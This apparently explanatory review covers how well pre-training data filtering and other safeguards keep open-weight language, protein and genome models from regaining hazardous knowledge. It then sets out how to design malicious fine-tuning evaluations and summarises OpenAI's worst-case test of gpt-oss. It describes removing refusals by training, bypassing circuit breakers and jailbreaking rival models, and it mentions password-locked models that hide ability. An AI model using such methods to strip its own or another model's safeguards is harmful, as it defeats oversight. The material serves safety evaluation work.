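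Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not much of a barrier in absolute terms, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost about $50 in rented computing power. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP paper reports a cost of over $200,000 for its datasets and questions, which cover relatively harmless material, and genuinely hazardous data would probably require scarcer expertise. Nobody has measured how good that data would need to be.

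The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, well below Llama's 70%, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out. None of the models had instruction training. Several frontier developers say they filter hazardous text from pre-training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings apply to those models.

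### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, so someone with the right document, or a search tool that finds it, can get around the filter without training the model. The researchers note that the model may add little in that case, because the person could have read the document directly. It could still help if the document is hard to understand or apply.

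A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. Circuit breaking covers this gap because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the prompt included the relevant passage. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage.

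The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats. This did not substantially reduce the models' scores and often raised them. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They explain that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere. If so, filtering would limit a model's dangerous knowledge of viruses but do little to preserve its refusals.

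### Whether filtering holds up in larger models

The main follow-ups from 2026 use smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, but each covers a range of sizes, so they show how the effects of filtering change as models grow. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. A token filter can cut one medical paragraph from a news story and keep the rest, whereas a document filter must keep or drop the entire story.

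Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend up to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size on the removed topics and stayed small on everything else.

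Roland and colleagues also propose an alternative to filtering. During pre-training, they direct much of what the model learns about each sensitive topic into a separate module, which the developer can later switch off. With the module off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data. A developer of closed models could keep the module on for trusted customers only. However, they fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per topic, and expect an adversary with more data or computing power to recover part of the missing ability.

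A filtered model that starts further behind an unfiltered one does not necessarily take longer to catch up. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. They also tested a new defence that periodically interrupts pre-training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

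| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
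| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20, with little loss in general text prediction. The trend is promising, but 2 million tokens is still very little training. The researchers also changed some settings for the largest models, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

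Document filtering looks far weaker in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*. Their largest filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of its pre-training data. The 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.055%, a share about 100 times as large. Document filtering also had only a small advantage over unlearning. Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover from document filtering as from the unlearning method RMU, compared with 13 times as many for token removal.

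Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A model gets better at predicting medical articles as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer questions about them. If this is right, the small token counts understate how much training it takes to restore usable knowledge. The studies also differ in topic, model size and strictness of filtering, and no experiment has separated these causes.

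It is also unclear what to expect from frontier models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, larger models recovered from document filtering with slightly fewer tokens, even though they had trained on about nine times as much data. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pre-training data to recover. A frontier model may lose more knowledge to filtering but also relearn that knowledge more efficiently.

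### Models of proteins and genomes

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological sequence models, which learn from proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are typically open-weight and much smaller than frontier language models, so fine-tuning them takes little compute. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

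*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined whether fine-tuning could undo this kind of exclusion. Fine-tuning improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, but as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. We therefore can't tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that some of Evo 2's ability may have survived the filter. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from the model's internal activations. The probe predicted the effects of mutations and virulence about as well as a model trained without filtering. Fine-tuning also recovered excluded knowledge quickly in some cases. So a low score on the model's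 ordinary output may overstate how much a filter has removed.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights from scratch, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral protein sequences, but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, it became considerably better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered model achieved only 36% of the unfiltered model's improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins.

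Fine-tuning restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost $47–79 in computing time and slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Unlike the language models, the protein models needed a greater share of their pre-training data to recover as they got larger, so cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. But each result comes from a single training run, and the tests measured predictions about viral proteins, which is very different from measuring the ability to cause harm.

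Data is also less of a barrier for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. A lack of fine-tuning skill may not hold them back for long either. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents increasingly do the engineering for their users, which leaves cost as the main barrier. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling access to the data. Their models became good at predicting a viral family's proteins mainly by training on that family, so restricting data on a newly discovered family could limit what an adversary can teach a model about it.

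## Designing a fine-tuning test

The effect of fine-tuning on a model depends on who does it. The Booster defence withstood weak training but not stronger training, and password-locked models recovered more capability from good demonstrations than from mediocre ones. Evaluators therefore have to decide which adversary they are simulating before they begin training.

### Choosing the adversary

An adversary's success depends on skill, computing power, data and time, so evaluators should specify all four. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users do not alter the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can train an adapter on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and build agents, systems that let a model use tools over many steps. Well-resourced actors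 have the expertise, private data and money of a company that develops models. The table gives a budget for each of the three groups that alter weights.

| | Skilled developer | Professional team | Well-resourced actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can use published fine-tuning tools | Can retrain all the weights and build agents | Comparable to a model developer's own staff |
| Computing budget | $36 | $40,000 | $1 million or more |
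| Data | Public datasets and the model's own successful attempts | Tasks collected or bought from the field | Private data and tasks written by experts |
| Time | A weekend | Two months | Six months |

The smallest computing budget comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The largest matches that of the adversary assumed in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The middle budget and the times are illustrative. At the first study's price of about $4.50 an hour for one high-end chip, $40,000 buys nearly 9,000 hours.

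Testers should fine-tune an open-weight model with the budget of the most capable group likely to share its work, not just the budget of a typical user, who may download a version that such a group has altered.

A definition can also leave out realistic cases. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's plans and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights. An adversary could build on that model without paying for the retraining, but OpenAI's definition did not cover this case.

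### What a small budget can buy

Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one high-end chip, without a stronger model or outside help. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and solved an average of 58% of 36 capture-the-flag exercises in a single attempt.

The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent. They let the agent retry failed exercises, gave it more steps per attempt, and had it rewrite its instructions after each failure. They also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at other exercises, and had it redesign the agent's workflow. The best result within the budget was a success rate of at least 81%, more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms. Rewriting the instructions worked best, though more attempts or more steps also helped considerably.

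Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent's performance on new exercises. But longer training made its answers less varied, so it benefited less from retrying.

Part of the headline gain comes from extra attempts. The baseline counts one attempt, while the best result counts an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can retry in private, for example by analysing a program on their own computer. A live system may lock an account after a few failures, so the success rate on the first attempt matters most there. The attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found usually takes more computing power. A test should therefore specify whether the attacker can retry.

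At this budget, an attacker would gain more from better instructions and retries than from training. Evaluators who leave out the instructions and retries will underestimate what a cheap attack can do. If they add them at the same time as the training, they will attribute gains to the training that came from the instructions and retries.

### Setting up the arms

To find out where a gain comes from, evaluators can give the same test to several versions of the model, or arms, each of which adds one change to the last. Here is an invented example:

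| Arm | Tasks attempted | Success among attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Refusals removed | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Tools added | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Domain training added | 100% | 62% | 62% |

The total gain is 42 points, of which 20 come from removing refusals, 15 from tools and 7 from domain training. Evaluators who tested only the first and last versions might credit all 42 points to domain training.

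The split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the evaluators add tools before they remove refusals. The model still attempts only half the tasks but succeeds in 55% of its attempts, so its score rises from 20% to 27.5%. Removing refusals then raises the score to 55%. The two changes still add 35 points in total, but tools account for 7.5 of them instead of 15, because they can't help with tasks that the model declines.

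A fair way to divide the gain is to average each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory. In this example, tools get 11.25 points and removing refusals gets 23.75. Including domain training would require all eight combinations of the three changes, twice as many arms as in the table. If eight arms are too many, evaluators can state the order they used and add one arm for the two changes most likely to affect each other. They should start domain training from the version without refusals, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake fewer refusals for a new skill.

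METR (2024) measured how much OpenAI's fine-tuning and METR's own later changes each improved GPT-4's score on 195 agent tasks. The base model solved 5%, and OpenAI's fine-tuning raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools, changed the prompts and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%. This 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it may be understated because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service. The earlier 25-point gain is probably overstated because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model.

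To measure marginal risk, evaluators need additional test arms in which rival models get the same training. Suppose the fully trained model scores 62%, and its best rival scores 50% as released but 60% after equivalent training. The new model then adds only 2 points to what an adversary could already reach, but a comparison with the rival as released would suggest 12. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss's rivals, so its comparison has this bias. Evaluators also need to tune the training settings for each rival, since settings chosen for one model may not suit another.

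A final arm can be a control model that gets the same amount of training on unrelated material. If its score rises as much as the domain-trained model's, the domain data probably did not cause the gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a textbook control for a similar purpose.

### Protecting the measurement

Evaluators need separate tasks for training the model, for choosing among trained versions, and for the final test. If they choose a version by its score on the final test, they partly select for luck. If ten equally capable versions are tested and each score has an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 8 points above the versions' true ability. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in cybersecurity by training on easier exercises, using a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and keeping professional-level exercises for the final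 test.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) similarly advises evaluators to improve the model on a development set of tasks and then measure it on a test set. If the model scores much higher on the development set, the evaluators may have fitted it to the peculiarities of those tasks.

A model with a browser can also look up the answers. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues had a model list websites that held solutions or source code for their exercises, repeated the search to find more, and blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained an exercise's flag or, with a few exceptions, its name. Afterwards they saw no cheating with the browser. Blocking doesn't help if the solution was in the model's pre-training data, so unpublished questions are safer. For one biology test, OpenAI asked experts to write up laboratory procedures they had used that were not online.

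METR recommends collecting specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a task on which a model did well. Such evidence could be a long word-for-word quotation from a published solution, or a program that works the first time on a task that should need debugging. Without this rule, a developer could dismiss inconvenient successes as memorisation.

Evaluators also have to count refusals separately from failures, and keyword searches will not catch every refusal. METR's examples include a model that wrongly claims it can't use the internet, and one that does part of a task and suggests that somebody else finish it. METR calls these spurious failures, which a little training or a bug fix would solve on almost any task. A mistake about a difficult technical concept is a real failure, because it has no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, such as when an agent checks every step so carefully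 that it runs out of budget. Working faster would help on that task but might cause errors on others.

Evaluators should correct spurious failures even during the final test, but they may work on real failures only with the development tasks. METR lets them either fix a spurious failure and rerun the task or count the attempt as a success. Rerunning is better for measuring capability, since a model that refuses a task might also have failed it. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

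Finally, evaluators should measure general ability before and after training, on tasks outside the field, and limit how much of that ability a trained version may lose. A looser limit can allow more harmful models, as Hossain and colleagues found when they relaxed TamperBench's limit from 10% to 20%.

### Effort curves and when to stop

A single score is weak evidence of what more effort would achieve, so evaluators should plot scores against effort. Effort can mean money, training examples, working hours or attempts per task, whichever is likely to limit the adversary.

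Evaluators can use one run with a large budget to measure performance at many smaller budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a hacking exercise as solved at a given budget only if the agent used no more than that amount on it, so evaluators can calculate the agent's score at every lower budget after the run. The scores at low budgets could be too low, because an agent that knows its budget might use it better. For training, evaluators can save copies of the model during the run and test them all.

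The benefit of a larger budget varies between studies. In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents showed no further improvement beyond 500,000 tokens per task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, by contrast, success on hacking exercises rose steadily with spending. These studies used different tasks as well as different models, so they don't show that newer models always make better use of large budgets.

The scale of the plot matters too. Suppose a model's score rises 6 points with each tenfold increase in spending, from 50% at $40 to 56% at $400, 62% at $4,000 and 68% at $40,000. The curve looks almost flat towards the end on an ordinary scale, but it is a straight line with no sign of a ceiling on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

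Even a flat curve may reflect a poor training method. Suppose training on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples gives scores of 40%, 48%, 50% and 50%. The model may have reached its limit, or it may have learned all it can from those examples. If better examples raise the score to 64%, 50% was the limit of the first set, not of the model. Mediocre demonstrations held back password-locked models in this way, and RL can stall when a model never succeeds at the task.

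Redwood Research also suggests that supervised fine-tuning might need more examples than the evaluators have, and that some models might acquire, from reading a prompt, abilities that ordinary training can't teach effectively. The problem could also lie in the agent's software. Wei and colleagues saw agents repeat the same command without making progress, so extra steps achieved little. Interrupting the loop might have improved those agents' performance.

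Several checks can help evaluators tell a poor method from a real limit on the model's ability. They can try a different kind of training, or test whether their method recovers the known ability of a password-locked model. They can also sort the tasks by difficulty. METR expects success to be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and close to zero on the hardest, so frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation has gone wrong.

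Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and that they show it has. For development work more generally, METR would have evaluators stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of remaining failure. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. That second attempt is probably the strongest check on a score that has leveled off, because a new team is less likely to share the first one's blind spots.

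### How many questions are enough

A gain can also be luck. If a model answers *n* independent questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the usual estimate of the random error in its score is

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

OpenAI compared models with human experts on 52 questions about unpublished laboratory procedures. For a model that gets about half right, the standard error is √(0.25 / 52), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. A gain of 5 points, or two to three questions, is too small to detect with this test.

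Evaluators can make the comparison more precise by giving both versions the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such results question by question, because luck in the choice of questions then affects both versions and partly cancels out. If *b* is the number of questions that only the trained model gets right and *c* is the number that only the original gets right, then

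standard error of the gain = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*] / *n*.

Suppose the original model answers 26 of the 52 questions correctly and the trained model answers 29 correctly, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. If training corrected five wrong answers and made two correct answers wrong, *b* is 5 and *c* is 2.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
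| 52 different questions for each version | 9.8 points | −13 to +25 points |
| The same 52 questions | 5.0 points | −4 to +16 points |
| The same 400 questions, with the same rates of change | 1.8 points | +2 to +9 points |

Pairing halves the standard error, but with 52 questions the confidence interval for the gain still includes zero. About 310 paired questions would give an 80% chance of detecting this gain. Without pairing, each version would need nearly 1,200 questions.

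Pairing helps less if the two versions disagree more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that for typical pairs of models, the error in a paired comparison is about as large as in one model's score. That would be 7 points here, though it may be less if the trained model and its original are more alike than a typical pair.

Wang separates two sources of noise in test scores, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to each question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second source, but it was usually the larger one in paired comparisons, which compare two models question by question. On HumanEval, a test of 164 coding problems, the smallest detectable difference between models scoring near 50% was about 11 points in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging reduced this to 8 points,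 and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Extra questions reduce the standard error less if they are closely related. OpenAI's experts wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures, or 156 in all. If these were independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 4 points. But if a model gets either all three questions about each procedure right or all three wrong, 156 questions provide no more information than 52, and the standard error is still 7 points. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test about a third of its correct size.

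*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40–60% too small. Its own method checks for this problem by comparing two sets of answers from the same model as if they came from different models. If this often produces a "significant" difference, the evaluators have underestimated the error.

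Two training runs on the same data can, by chance, produce models of different ability, so an attacker can train several copies and keep the best. Evaluators should do the same, as long as they use development tasks to choose the copy and new tasks to measure it.

### Thresholds and future attackers

Before they see any scores, evaluators should specify what result would change the decision. Otherwise a developer can look at a score of 58% and conclude that the danger starts at 60%. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Since new tests sometimes require changes, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before using them.

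A rule also has to allow for noise. Suppose a developer treats 60% as dangerous and the trained model scores 50%. On 52 questions, the 95% confidence interval reaches 64%, so the test can't rule out that the model is dangerous. On 400 independent questions, it reaches only 55%. Finding no significant difference from an existing model doesn't show that the two perform equally well, since a small test will often miss a real difference. Evaluators should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that size.

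If the interval includes the threshold, METR's example protocol (2024) lets evaluators either treat the model as above the threshold or repeat all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a correction for the extra chances to pass by luck. But repeating the same tasks can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only a few of them, so a small test may need new tasks.

A fine-tuning test can't prove that published weights will remain safe, because future attackers may have better methods, stronger models to learn from and years in which to work. But a test that finds a dangerous capability is conclusive, because the evaluators have already done what an attacker would need to do. If they find none, they have learned that their methods and budget were not enough to produce one. Testing only the released model assumes an attacker who never trains it, which is much less realistic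 for open weights than assuming one limited to the evaluators' methods and budget.

Evaluators can add a safety margin to allow for later progress. In the earlier example, where each tenfold increase in spending added 6 points, a hundredfold increase would add 12. A model that scored 62% at the tested budget would then have a projected score of 74%, and would fail if the danger threshold were 70%. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, and a new method could break it. METR therefore recommends checking later whether models reached or exceeded the projected performance. Tse and colleagues add that developers should test again after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. Developers can't recall weights they have already published, but they can use new test results to inform the next release.

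### Keeping the trained model secure

A fine-tuning test may produce a model more dangerous than the one the developer plans to release. Because someone could steal or abuse such a model, METR treats possessing the weights as a decision that needs its own safety threshold. Before training starts, evaluators should decide where to store the weights, who may use them and when to delete them.

A small adapter file needs as much protection as a full set of weights. If the base model is open-weight, a thief needs only the adapter to rebuild the trained version. Evaluators also have to secure intermediate copies, backups, harmful training data and records of the model's answers. They should finish any repeat measurements and the second team's attempt before deleting the model, because nobody can check a disputed result without the weights.

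Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private and published only a general account of the training, which isn't detailed enough for outsiders to fully reproduce the test. Evaluators can partly make up for this by publishing the adversary's budget, each arm's score and the effort curves, and by showing the sensitive details to trusted reviewers.

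## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a team at the company trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it had become. Wallace and colleagues reported the results on 5 August 2025 and called the process malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate of the released version is a poor measure of possible harm once someone removes the refusals.

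OpenAI used the results in a decision under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework sets a "High" threshold in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could do without it. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss for self-improvement because they thought it was far from the High threshold. They also expected little gain from further training, since the model had already had RL on many software and research problems.

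### The adversary and the training

The test assumes an adversary that is a skilled team with strong RL software, knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect data in the hazardous field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but that can't build a model of this quality from scratch. These assumptions roughly fit what the model cost. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4.50 an hour, the price in Wei and colleagues' study of hacking agents, that comes to about $9.5 million, so $1 million would cover about a tenth of it.

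OpenAI's researchers acted as the adversary, with the same RL methods that the company uses for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders had comparable methods, so in this respect the test was probably stronger than a real attack would have been in 2025.

The team trained the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks such as the science test GPQA, unlike some smaller models that were damaged by harmful fine-tuning. The team then used domain training to try to improve the model in one field. For biology, they trained it on material from the field and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised capture-the-flag exercises in a computer terminal.

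OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models that an adversary could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared them with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High capability. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The cybersecurity tests used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

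### Biology

Four of OpenAI's biology tests have human baselines. The table combines figures from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to people without experience in the field | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
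| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure (108 questions) | 42% for the median expert; 54% for a stricter baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure (52 questions) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After its refusals were removed, gpt-oss passed the expert baseline during training. The rival models also refused many of these questions, but the researchers got around that with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. Comparing the released gpt-oss with its rivals would therefore have shown a large gap unrelated to skill. The fine-tuned model scored within the margin of error of all three open-weight rivals.

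Finding errors in procedures was the model's weakest area. Early experiments had already shown this, so the researchers added training aimed at it, but the model still fell short of the experts. Because ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which a model may have seen in pre-training, the team built TroubleshootingBench from scientists' own unpublished procedures. Its questions concern mistakes in physical technique, which written instructions tend not to cover. The team kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures it received, and 12 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience took the test. An expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4%.

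TroubleshootingBench is also the clearest sign that the release added to what open-weight models could already do. Both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the open-weight rivals. Some of that lead may come from browsing, which OpenAI generally allowed gpt-oss but not the rivals. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight rival scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

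The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. But in the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge. The model card's figures come from the release version of gpt-oss, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, and a one-point difference could easily be noise.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, provided a partly independent check by running four tests with OpenAI. The tests covered knowledge of pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and very rare expertise. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. That lead is small for tests of this size, as the virology test had 101 questions and the test of rare expertise had only 70. OpenAI also says the browsing software for DeepSeek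 introduced some uncertainty. In a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and manual red teaming, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This weakened the case that gpt-oss would give adversaries something new, so the conclusion about marginal risk depended partly on these two models.

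Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser. The specialised data apparently added less, as it did in several of the medical and chemistry experiments. The researchers also took the most common answer from several copies of the model on each multiple-choice question, but this did not raise the score.

### The o4-mini comparison

As a precaution, OpenAI removed hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's pre-training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved several biology datasets. If these measures weakened the model, an adversary might be able to restore the lost ability by training it on the removed text.

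Wallace and colleagues looked for such a weakness by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests of science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not halved its biology data, as it had for gpt-oss. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training, and the two performed about equally well, so the reduction had made no visible difference.

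The researchers conclude that reducing the data was not an easy way to make the model safer, and that an adversary may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The evidence for both conclusions is fairly weak, because o4-mini may differ from gpt-oss in many ways besides its biology data. Halving biology datasets, as OpenAI did, is also a much milder change than removing a topic. A fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still appear in some of them after half are removed. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on biological threats outright, and their models then scored about as well as guessing on the stricter version of their test.

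For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if an adversary added back the text that OpenAI's hazard filters removed entirely. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, and they list it as a limitation. They also note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge rather than on reasoning, and RL mainly improves reasoning.

### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training set had 264 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, university and unclassified levels, and the researchers kept the professional exercises for the final test. They ran the model 16 times on each exercise and reported the chance that it would solve the exercise at least once in 12 attempts. This measure is generous because, under the usual way of estimating it, an exercise that the model solves in only one of 16 attempts counts as 75% solved.

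Training made little difference. The score on professional exercises rose slightly but stayed within the original model's margin of error. Wallace and colleagues report that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The model card puts the fine-tuned version 3 points behind o3 on the professional exercises and calls the two comparable.

A harder test used five simulated networks, or cyber ranges, in which the model had to plan and link several steps to reach a goal. The researchers rated four of them as easy and one as medium, and thought a human professional could solve all five. Without hints, every model scored 0%. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any range even with them.

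A test on which every model scores 0% can show that a model is not ready to carry out such operations alone, but it can't show whether fine-tuning brought the model any closer. A model that used to fail at the first step and now fails at the last still scores 0%. Evaluators could have measured this progress by giving credit for each step completed.

The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, either as written or after gpt-oss had rephrased them. In another method, they had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of these methods raised the score by more than four points, and none would have brought it up to o3's level.

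An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the model's results:

share solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding within 16. If α is 0.5, 16 attempts are equivalent to only four independent ones, and the chance falls to 59%. From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for a well-funded group working on its own machines, but it would hardly be practical on a live system.

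Wallace and colleagues think the gain was small because the model mostly lacked general skill as an agent, rather than knowledge of security. It misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, dropped promising approaches too early, and sometimes gave up and guessed. Since gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of RL on agent tasks, a few hundred security exercises were unlikely to change these habits. Anti-refusal training and browsing had both improved the biology results, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

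This explanation is plausible, and it fits the results of Zhuo and colleagues, whose models gained about 10 points from similar exercises but probably had less agent training beforehand. But if general agent skills limit the model, an attacker might get further by improving the software around it than by training it on more security data. OpenAI used fairly simple software, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate setups, with one agent delegating tasks to others, improved performance. Wei and colleagues' hacking agent likewise gained most from better instructions.

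### Whether "below o3" means "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. The argument relies largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model generally scored at or below o3, so it should be below High too.

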